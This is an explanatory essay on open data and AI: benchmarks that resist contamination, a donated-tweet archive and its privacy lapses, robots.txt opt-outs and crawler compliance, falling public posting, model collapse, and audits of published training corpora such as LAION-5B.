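CASP avoids the problem by combining open training data with hidden test answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., October 2026) takes a similar approach in theoretical physics, using 50 research problems whose answers were not publicly available. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it, for example from five dimensions to four, so that looking up the old answer would not help.

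| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 21 | 26 |

As recently as February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models could not solve most of its research-level problems. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. Because web search had little effect, they infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This memorisation is a benefit of training on published research rather than contamination, because the models still had to adapt what they remembered. Weaker models sometimes failed to do so. For example, with web search, Gemini and GLM both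 applied five-dimensional formulas from an earlier paper to a four-dimensional problem.

Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks. They have also posted the problems online, where developers of later models may collect them. However, keeping a test private prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in it. Several of Astra's answers seemed wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

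A test therefore needs a steady supply of new questions. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, promises to add questions regularly from newly published research. CASP's supply is more secure, because laboratories keep measuring new structures for their own purposes. For the 2024 contest, 56 research groups provided structures that were not yet public. Once such structures enter the Protein Data Bank, later models can train on them.

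## Can open records give people and AI systems a shared context?

Open records can give strangers a shared context, meaning a body of records that several people or AI systems consult and know the others can consult. Teams that enter CASP, for example, learn from the same protein archive, and each team knows that its rivals do too. A randomised experiment found that adding articles to Wikipedia changed what scientists wrote. There is much less evidence that open records help a community organise itself, or that AI systems connected to them give more accurate answers. In theory, a poor record that everyone relies on can leave a group worse informed than it would be with no record.

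### Having a fact and knowing that others have it

Suppose a meeting moves from room A to room B, and the organiser tells each of ten people privately. All ten know about the move, but none knows whether the others do, so some may go to room A to look for the rest. If the organiser instead announces the move while all ten are listening, each person knows the new room, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know that as well. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge. The private messages create only mutual knowledge, because each person knows the fact but can't be sure that the others do.

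A public web page falls in between. Anyone can see that it exists and that others could open it, but not who else has read it. A closed group can get much the same benefit from a private database that all its members can search. Openness matters when someone needs to point a stranger to an entry, or when people use AI systems from different companies.

Two language models trained on the same encyclopedia have probably learned many of the same facts. But their users can't easily tell which ones, and either model may recall a fact wrongly. If both models look up the same entry and link to it, their users can confirm that the two answers come from the same text. People who want to know what information others are using therefore need a record they can look up, even if models have already been trained on it.

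### The Wikipedia experiment

In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether Wikipedia articles influence research. Articles often resemble recent research, but that could be because volunteers write about subjects that are already growing. Thompson and Hanley commissioned PhD students to write 43 chemistry articles on topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, according to a news report by Zastrow (2017). In January 2015 they published a random half of the articles and kept the rest as a control group. Scientists later used the ideas in the published articles more in their own papers than the ideas in the control group.

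The experiment was small, covering forty-three articles in one science, and took place years before chatbots began answering chemists' questions. It also can't show why the ideas spread. Chemists may have learned new facts, which required only access to the articles, or they may have adopted the articles' terms because other chemists would recognise them, which relied on shared context. Wider use of the ideas also doesn't mean the chemistry was better, since an error in a published article could have spread in the same way.

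### A public archive of one community's tweets

Encyclopedias summarise what people have concluded and leave out most of the conversation behind those conclusions. Many online communities had much of that conversation on Twitter, now X. The Community Archive is a public database of tweets that their writers donated, and other people's programs can read it through an interface (an API). Many of the donors belong to a loose scene that its members call "tpot", short for "this part of Twitter", whose interests include software, AI, meditation and building communities.

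The Community Archive began after Twitter restricted access to its data. Harvard's *Geotweet Archive v2.0*, a collection of tweets with locations attached, ends on 12 July 2023, when Twitter closed its free API. By September 2024, Twitter was charging $5,000 for a million tweets, according to *Upload to the Community Archive!*, the post that launched the project. Francisco Carvalho, who runs the archive, wrote the post under the pen name xiq. Omar Shehata, who posts as DefenderOfBasic, had built a prototype in July 2024.

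A platform that closes its API still can't easily stop users from sharing their own data. In *Twitter shut off API access*, Shehata compares the project to OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. Several large companies had failed to match Google's private map data, and Shehata says they succeeded only when they jointly funded an open alternative.

To contribute, a user asks X for a copy of their account history, waits a day or more for the file, and uploads it through the archive's website. The archive takes the user's profile, tweets, likes, and lists of followers and accounts followed, but not direct messages, email addresses or deleted tweets. Contributors can leave out their likes, publish only a range of dates, or delete the whole upload later. They release their data under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows any use, including training language models. This makes their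 own tweets open data, unlike most of the pages in Common Crawl.

*The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed copy of the archive with 5,374,594 posts from 244 accounts. The live archive has since grown to 12 million tweets from 334 contributors, according to xiq's *Epistemic Garden Index*. An earlier funding appeal, Manifund's *building tooling to map how ideas spread*, put the total at 16 million, apparently because it included about 11 million tweets that contributors had liked.

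At Twitter's 2024 price, 12 million tweets would have cost $60,000. Storing and serving them costs much less than paying the people who do the work. In the Manifund appeal, $80,000 of the $100,000 target was for two people's living costs and pay, and $10,000 was for computing, travel and other running costs. Small donors have given about €6,000 in total, according to the Community Archive's public accounts. As with Common Crawl, most of the support seems to come from a few larger backers who are willing to pay for everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, pledged to match $50,000 of donations, and Beth Barnes of the AI evaluation group METR has funded xiq.

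### Tracing ideas through the archive

The organisers want to find out where ideas come from and how they change as they spread. One question in the Manifund appeal is whether "Barbenheimer", the 2023 craze for seeing the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* together, arose on its own or came from a marketing campaign. The organisers also hope to help people find collaborators. *Exoskeletons for online communities* (Variengien and xiq, 2025) argues that online communities lose a lot of value because the right people never meet and good insights stay in isolated discussions. Volunteer communities can't assign people to tasks as a company can, so the paper proposes AI services that introduce members to each other and map their debates.

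Prototypes include Keyword Trends, which charts how often contributors used a word, Birdseye, which groups a person's tweets by subject, and Magic Search, which suggests people to meet based on their posts. At a hackathon in New York, 40 people produced 16 tools and pieces of research. The organisers have not published any measure of whether these tools led to more collaborations or better decisions.

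Duderstadt and colleagues used the archive to study how new words spread. They picked 100 words that were absent before 2018 and common afterwards, and divided the accounts into a well-connected core and a periphery based on who follows whom. They included only tweets from before June 2024 by people who exported their data after that, because someone who exported in 2023 would otherwise seem to have ignored everything that came later.

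The core used the new words earlier than the periphery. The difference would be far too large to be due to chance if each tweet were independent evidence, but tweets by the same person are not independent, and the most active fifth of accounts wrote 64% of the posts. The order also doesn't show that the periphery learned the words from the core, because the list includes "covid", "chatgpt" and "kamala", which both groups surely picked up from the news.

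Xiq and Alexandre Variengien have also tried to reconstruct the history of particular ideas. They first used software to group tweets by meaning, then asked Google's Gemini 3 to find stories in each group. The model invented references and mistook jokes for important events, and xiq graded its work between C+ and B−. In *discovering the postrat canon in the community archive*, xiq describes a better method that starts from the 100 tweets that contributors quoted most. For each one, the software collects the tweets that quote it and tweets with a similar meaning, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarises and rates the resulting story. Of the 35 highest-rated stories, 18 began with the same prolific writer.

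Missing accounts can distort such a history. In xiq's *deriving strands of discourse from a single tweet*, the history of one popular diagram about building communities leaves out Fractal NYC, a neighbourhood project that fitted the diagram almost perfectly. One reader commented that people from Fractal NYC had attended the archive's hackathon but had probably never uploaded their tweets. The reader added that the project had started under another name. Xiq and Variengien noticed the gap because they knew the scene. An AI system working only from the archive could easily have missed it.

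The organisers don't claim that the sample is representative. Contributors chose to take part, and xiq lists eight missing accounts that matter to the scene. Duderstadt and colleagues compare the archive to a 1977 study of a karate club, which researchers still use because it recorded one small network in full. The comparison is a fair defence of using the archive to test methods, but a weaker defence of using it to write the community's history.

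Xiq also reports that Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, has suggested that leading laboratories train on the archive. At roughly 30 tokens per tweet, 12 million tweets come to 360 million tokens, or about 0.002% of a 20-trillion-token training run. The Books3 results suggest that a large model might still memorize some of the tweets, but letting it search the archive would give it the community's history more reliably.

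### Consent, private posts and imitation

Tweets often name or reply to people who never agreed to take part. In their fixed copy, Duderstadt and colleagues replaced account names with codes and scrambled the identification numbers. This protects people from casual readers, but if a tweet is still online, anyone can probably find its author and the rest of the conversation by searching X for its exact words.

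A browser extension released in September 2025 made the problem worse for a time. It sends tweets to the archive as its users browse X, and xiq later acknowledged that it was collecting most of the tweets they saw, regardless of author. Xiq considered limiting collection to people who had opted in, mainly to improve the quality of the data, and now says the extension works that way. Duderstadt and colleagues write that every post in their dataset has its author's consent. Their copy predates the extension, so this may be true of their dataset even if it was not true of the live archive.

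Contributors also shared more than they intended. Twitter Circle, a feature that has since closed, let people post to a small chosen audience. *Uncovering a Privacy Vulnerability in the Community Archive*, by alice, recounts that a prospective contributor searched the archive for such posts in February 2025 and quickly found many. X's export files do not mark Circle posts, so the archive's software could not tell them from public ones. Xiq had assumed that the exports left them out. Almost four weeks after the report, and hours after alice set a deadline for going public, xiq emailed users to announce that the archive was blocking the affected dates and raw downloads. Alice found some of the posts and files still available afterward.

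Imitation is another worry. The launch post suggested that someone could train a language model on an active user's tweets to make a "digital twin". The archive's privacy policy tells contributors that others may train models on their data, and warns that malicious people could use it to infer things about their psychology or write targeted phishing messages. Contributors can delete their uploads, but that does not remove copies others have downloaded or models they have trained.

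Shehata would rather search a person's real posts than have a model make up an answer. Shehata's example is Patrick McKenzie, a writer on technology and finance with about 60,000 tweets, who has answered many common questions several times. Search avoids attributing invented words to someone, but the licence lets others build the twin instead.

Xiq's general reply to these worries is that tweets are already public, so anyone with enough money and determination could do the same analysis. Xiq concedes that this does not settle the matter, because xiq is the one doing the analysis. Some early members valued being hard for outsiders to understand, since a young scene needed time to develop. Xiq thinks the scene has outgrown that need and will tell its own story better if it understands its ideas, but is still unsure whether the scene should be understood in public.

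### Connecting AI systems to government data

Governments publish records that raise fewer of these problems, but many people can't find or interpret them. In 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) finished pilots with government agencies in Brazil and Uruguay that let people ask questions about official data in ordinary language. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) reports that the Brazilian pilot covered parliamentary amendments and that Uruguay's energy directorate took part in the Uruguayan one. A related demonstration uses international aid records, which people can use to follow money from a government to the organisation that receives it.

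The pilots use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call outside tools and data sources. The model turns a person's question into a request to the data portal, receives the matching records, and writes an answer that links to them. Two people using different AI systems could then check whether their answers came from the same records. OKFN is proposing a standard citation format for AI tools, which would make such checks easier.

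A model can link to its source and still give a wrong answer, because it may choose the wrong dataset, misinterpret what a column measures, or add the figures up incorrectly. OKFN's *New Field Guide* (2026) recommends checking arithmetic and separating facts from interpretation. Thaimai adds that a model needs clear definitions and help from human experts to avoid misreading the data. Neither account gives an accuracy figure. A useful test would be to ask a model the same questions with and without the connection to the data and have officials grade the answers.

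Cost may also limit the use of such systems, because somebody has to pay for the computing time each answer uses. Gustavo Suarez of Uruguay's digital government agency said the challenge now is to keep token consumption sustainable.

### When a public record makes a group worse informed

Even when people use a record accurately, it can cause trouble if it is poor and they care too much about agreeing with each other. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this with people who each estimate an unknown quantity. They all see the same public record, with precision a, and each also has private information, with precision b. Precision is 1 divided by the average squared error, so a higher number means better information. The number r, from 0 to 1, measures how much people want to match the others' estimates instead of being right.

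If people cared only about being right, they would give the public record a weight of a/(a + b). But the record is also the best guide to what everyone else will guess, so people who want to match the others rely on it more. Their weight on it is

w = a / (a + b(1 − r)),

and the rest goes to their private information. The expected squared error is w²/a + (1 − w)²/b, which simplifies to

(a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))².

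The table shows the results when b is 10 and r is 0.75:

| Precision of public record (a) | Weight on the record | Expected squared error | Error if people cared only about being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no record) | 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.068 | 0.050 |

People should give a record with a precision of 1 a weight of 9%, but they give it 29%, which raises the average error by a third. The record needs a precision of 5 before people do as well as they did without it. Public information does harm here because people give too little weight to what they already know, whereas in the streetlight experiments it did harm because people left the exploring to others.

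Lars Svensson replied in a paper whose subtitle gives its conclusion, *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. In the model, making the public record slightly more precise increases the error only if

a < b(1 − r)(2r − 1).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, b/8, when r is 0.75. Making the public record more precise can therefore do harm only if people's private information is more than eight times as precise as that record. Svensson considered that unlikely in practice.

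The eightfold rule applies to improving an existing record. The same formula gives a less reassuring answer about whether to create one. A record is worse than none whenever a is less than b(2r − 1), which is 5 in the example, or half the precision of private information. A record with a precision of 3 would give an error of 0.120, so the group would be better off without it, even though any improvement to it would help. If a record is at least as precise as people's private information, neither creating it nor improving it does harm.

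The model also assumes that agreement has no value for the group as a whole. Each person gains by being closer to the others, but these gains cancel out. When agreement does benefit the group, such as when engineers need to choose the same file format, it may be sensible to rely heavily on a public record. Colombo and Femminis note that later research found Morris and Shin's result inconclusive about the social value of public information.

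People with no private information always benefit from a better public record, as Morris and Shin point out. In *The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed*, Chan (2021) extends the model to groups in which only some people have private information, and finds that the gain from a more precise record always outweighs the loss from people neglecting what they know privately. A newcomer to tpot, or an AI system that knows nothing about it, would therefore probably gain from the Community Archive despite its gaps. A long-standing member has more to lose by trusting the archive over their own memory, especially if everyone else repeats the archive's version. Official statistics carry less of this risk, because few people know a country's energy use or aid spending better than the agency that records it.

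## Is open data becoming scarcer?

Archives of proteins, tweets and the web text that language models learn from stay current only if people keep adding to them. Since 2023, many news publishers and other popular sites have told AI companies not to crawl them, and programmers post far fewer routine questions on Stack Overflow. But most small websites are still open, as are the copies of web pages that Common Crawl and others made earlier. The supply of public text will probably last longer than forecasters first expected.

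### How a robots.txt file works

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, when automated crawlers were starting to overload web servers. Before a well-behaved crawler collects any pages, it requests this file and looks for rules addressed to it. For example:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
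Crawl-delay: 30
```

Under the first rule, GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, should stay off the whole site. Under the second, every other crawler should avoid one folder and wait 30 seconds between pages.

Nothing on the server enforces these rules. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) notes that the official version of the format, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2022, is a voluntary standard. Whether ignoring the file breaks the law is a separate question. To enforce the rules, a site has to refuse the crawler's requests, either on its own server or through a network company such as Cloudflare. Even then, a crawler can get in by giving a false name.

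The format also requires owners to know the name of every crawler they want to exclude. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that 4.5% of the websites it examined had blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

### How many sites have closed

Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains behind three corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each corpus (3,950 after removing overlaps) and 10,000 more at random. They tracked each site's instructions from 2016 to April 2024 using old copies from the Internet Archive. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler run by any of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

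In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from restricted sites. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% over the same period. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that site owners could list in robots.txt to block AI training.

Some sites barred certain crawlers but allowed others. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI, while sites with only 13.3% barred Common Crawl and sites with 1% barred Google's search crawler. Terms of service were stricter. Roughly half the text in the three corpora came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use, though crawlers generally can't read such terms.

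Later audits count sites instead of text, and their results depend heavily on which sites they include. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries in October 2026. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic, and popular sites were 4 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over a quarter of the thousand most visited sites worldwide block OpenAI's crawler. A small minority of sites can therefore withhold a much larger share of the text developers want.

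Lawenda took the European site lists from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. To measure the bias, Lawenda drew a random sample from Slovakia's official domain register. In that sample, 4.3% of sites had opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

News sites have restricted AI crawlers fastest. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that, among sites a media-rating organisation considers reputable, the share barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did so. More than half of the reputable sites barred GPTBot, against fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. If a crawl began with equal amounts of text from each group, obeying these bans would leave it about two-thirds misinformation.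 Real crawls contain much less misinformation, and developers can filter some of it out, but obeying the bans still increases its share.

### Which crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. The researchers installed increasingly strict versions of the file, each for two weeks, and recorded what crawlers did. The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that followed the rules. When the whole site was off limits, a crawler scored 100% if it requested only the robots.txt file.

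| Crawler | Main purpose | Only one folder allowed | Whole site off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 0% | 3% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | 44% | 4% |

Some violations may come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. That could explain Applebot's poor score, because Applebot obeyed robots.txt in a smaller test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024). The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl also obeyed it in that test, but Bytespider ignored it in both tests. Of 23 lesser-known crawlers in the smaller test, 20 never requested the file.

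TollBit, a company that charges AI crawlers on publishers' behalf, reports much worse figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 3.3% of AI requests broke robots.txt rules in late 2024 and 13.3% did in the second quarter of 2025. The share was about 30% by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts every request for a forbidden page, whatever its purpose.

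Much of the increase probably comes from page fetchers, which open a page when a chatbot user asks about something. TechRadar reports that crawling for training fell by about 15% in the second half of 2025, while live retrieval rose by about a third. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI and Perplexity treat a fetch as a visit by the user, so robots.txt may not apply, while Anthropic sets its fetcher to obey robots.txt. A publisher's opt-out is therefore fairly effective at keeping new articles out of the largest American developers' training crawls, but much less so for chatbots' answers.

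### Two causes of closure

*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) attributes the growing scarcity of open data to two processes. In "extractive enclosure", AI companies lock up the best data through exclusive contracts and lawsuits against other AI firms. In "defensive enclosure", owners restrict access to their sites because they feel exploited. Macpherson works for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, which publishes the CC licences.

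The evidence for defensive closure is strong. Search engines used to send websites visitors in return for copying their pages. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Google may now be sending fewer visitors too. *terms.txt* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches, in which people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

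But many site owners who appear to have opted out never chose to. Lawenda traced 78% of Czech opt-outs to default settings, nearly all of them on Shoptet, a platform for online shops that began adding an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet's setting, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. Owners rarely opt out when the choice is left to them. In each country, at most 2.1% of the sites using Cloudflare had switched on its ready-made opt-out file. Cloudflare has since made blocking training crawlers the default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements, from 15 September 2026. Audits of robots.txt files can't detect these blocks.

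Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt a site's owner. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton estimate that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking the crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that more than 40% of the 500 largest news sites still did not block them, and the risk of losing traffic may be one reason.

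The case for extractive closure is weaker, at least where it rests on exclusive contracts, because some of the best-known deals are not exclusive. Stack Overflow signed agreements with both Google and OpenAI in 2024, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells high-volume access to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* calls the Wikimedia deals "uncomfortably close to enclosure". That seems too harsh, because the companies are paying for a faster and more reliable service, and anyone can still download Wikipedia's text for free. When a text has no free version, though, even a non-exclusive contract can shut out a university laboratory that can't afford the fee.

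X charges for access to tweets, a restriction that the people who wrote them did not choose. The Living Library lists these charges as a defensive measure that harms researchers. But since March 2025 X has had the same owner as the AI developer xAI, which also gives that owner a reason to keep the data from competitors.

Measures meant to keep out AI companies also block organisations that do not build AI. Longpre and colleagues found that when a site barred any of the organisations in their study, it barred Common Crawl 83% of the time and the Internet Archive 32% of the time. Some owners do this to stop AI companies from getting their pages through the archives. Historians and other researchers who use the archives then lose access to those pages too.

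### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT

Open data can also become scarcer because people write less in public. A programmer who asks a chatbot for help gets a private answer, which the next person with the same problem can't find. But posting on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of chatbots.

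*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing posting there with posting on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. It found that Stack Overflow had 16% fewer posts than it would have had if it had followed the trend on the other sites, and attributed the difference to ChatGPT. The published version put the fall at 25% within six months, a figure that *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) repeats. If some Russian and Chinese programmers found ways to use ChatGPT, the true effect was larger.

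A 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025), found that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit. People may go to Reddit partly for company, which would make a chatbot a poorer substitute.

The remaining questions are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from the subjects that had been most common before ChatGPT to rarer ones. The same analysis of subjects for 2019 to 2022 found no similar shift, which makes it less likely that an older trend was responsible.

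These are shares, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions has risen. The advanced share rose 3.6-fold, but the number of advanced questions still fell if the total dropped by more than 72%. Losing basic questions may matter little for training, because old archives already contain millions of them. A shortage of questions about software released since ChatGPT would be more serious.

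Answers have changed too. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. Users who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers than their earlier trend predicted. Users who had mostly asked questions began to answer more, but their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The study had no comparison site, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes at the time.

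Wikipedia has lost readers while its crawler traffic has grown. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier, and it blamed AI summaries and a shift towards social video. In April 2025 it had reported that bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for 65% of the traffic that used the most server resources but only 35% of page views, because they request obscure pages that the servers have not cached.

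Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so having fewer readers could eventually mean fewer articles. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007, so chatbots can't have started that decline, but they may be adding to it. A study that Kim and colleagues cite found that both page views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject.

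### Training on the output of other models

As people post more AI-written text, later models will learn from it. When each model trains on the output of the one before, the results can gradually lose variety and accuracy, which is called model collapse.

A language model's training data is a sample, and rare facts and unusual phrasings are the most likely to drop out. For example, suppose you have a bag of ten marbles, each a different colour, and ten times you draw one, note its colour, and put it back. You then fill a new bag with marbles of the colours you noted. Each colour has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being missed, so the new bag will have between six and seven colours on average. A missing colour can't return, so if you keep making each bag from the last, you eventually end up with a single colour.

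In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement corpus, trained the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round.

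Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that nobody deletes the old data in practice. They repeated the experiment with small models that wrote children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to all the data collected so far.

In the marble example, one measure of variety is the chance that two draws from the bag, with the first marble put back, give different colours. This chance starts at 90%. If each bag replaces the last, it shrinks by a tenth every round and falls to 11% after 20 rounds. If you keep all the old marbles and add ten new ones each round, it is still about 85% after 20 rounds and never falls below 84%, because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the bag and its errors matter less.

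Keeping the human data prevents a runaway loss, but it doesn't make synthetic text as good as human text. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) shows mathematically that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) tested synthetic data at a larger scale and found that, when the training budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones learned 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did more harm, as theories of collapse predict. Rewriting starts from a human page, so it can preserve facts that a model writing on its own would leave out.

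### When public text might run out

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecast that developers would use up all high-quality public text before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, moved the likely date to between 2026 and 2032. They now counted well-filtered web pages, which experiments had shown could match books and other curated text, and allowed for training on the same text more than once. That put the supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

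The largest training run described earlier, for Alibaba's Qwen3, used 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. That is about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Closed laboratories rarely publish their totals, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which allows a rough estimate. Under a common rule of thumb, developers get the most from their compute by using 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, so the actual totals could be several times higher and still fall well short of 300 trillion.

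Synthetic text is also growing quickly. Arcee AI generated 8 trillion tokens of it for one family of models, equal to nearly 3% of Epoch's estimate for all usable public text. But text rewritten from old pages covers the same facts, so a model can't learn about this year's events from it.

Epoch's estimate includes text whose owners have told crawlers not to collect it. If the largest training sets grow 2.5-fold each year, halving the supply from 300 trillion tokens to 150 trillion would bring the date of exhaustion forward by only about nine months. Recent news and answers about new software could become scarce much sooner, because popular sites are closing to crawlers and fewer people are asking questions in public.

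## Does publishing training data make a model more trustworthy?

Developers who crawl the open web collect harmful pages along with useful ones. If they publish the resulting corpus, outsiders can search it for illegal images, private details and signs of bias. Such searches have found serious problems that the developers missed. But nobody can read trillions of tokens, and publishing a corpus does not prove that a developer trained a model on that text alone. Researchers have recently proved this for one small model, but it took considerable resources. Planted text, if well hidden, remains hard to find even in a published corpus.

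### What outsiders can check

Audits of published corpora have uncovered faults that the developers' descriptions did not mention. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reviews several. In C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, researchers found leaked test questions, unexpected sources, and a filter that disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Someone with only the finished model might have noticed that it knew little about those groups, but could not have traced the gap to a filter. Other auditors found pages labelled with the wrong language in multilingual corpora. Researchers can also change a published corpus and test how the change affects a model trained on it. For example, removing duplicates makes a model less likely to repeat its training text word for word.

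A user can also look for the source of a model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's fully open Olmo models and finds training documents that contain the same runs of words. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds. If a model attributes an odd quotation to a scientist, the user can see whether the words appear in the training data and on what kind of page.

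A match doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that page, since the same phrase may appear on thousands of other pages. The tool also misses facts that the model paraphrases.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery in an open training dataset concerned LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption. The nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained their model on parts of it. Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

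Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. Software turned each image into a digital fingerprint and compared it with fingerprints of images that child protection organisations had already identified, so nobody had to look at the pictures. Other programs searched for images similar to the matches, and outside organisations verified many of the new candidates. According to 404 Media, the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

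LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and spent eight months cleaning it. LAION (2024) describes checking the links against more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified. LAION could do this without opening any links because it had computed fingerprints for its images in early 2023, after researchers warned that someone could tamper with datasets made of links.

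LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links no longer work. But that bound applies only to images already on the lists, since matching can't find an image that nobody has reported. The cleaned dataset, released in August 2024, has 5.5 billion links. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it, so it no longer meets the strict definition of open data.

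LAION had filtered the original dataset for abuse material before releasing it, and concluded afterwards that filters alone are not reliable enough. Because the dataset was public, an outsider could find what the filters had missed. Outside inspection later exposed a privacy problem too, when Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children. LAION could confirm only some of these, but removed every link that matched.

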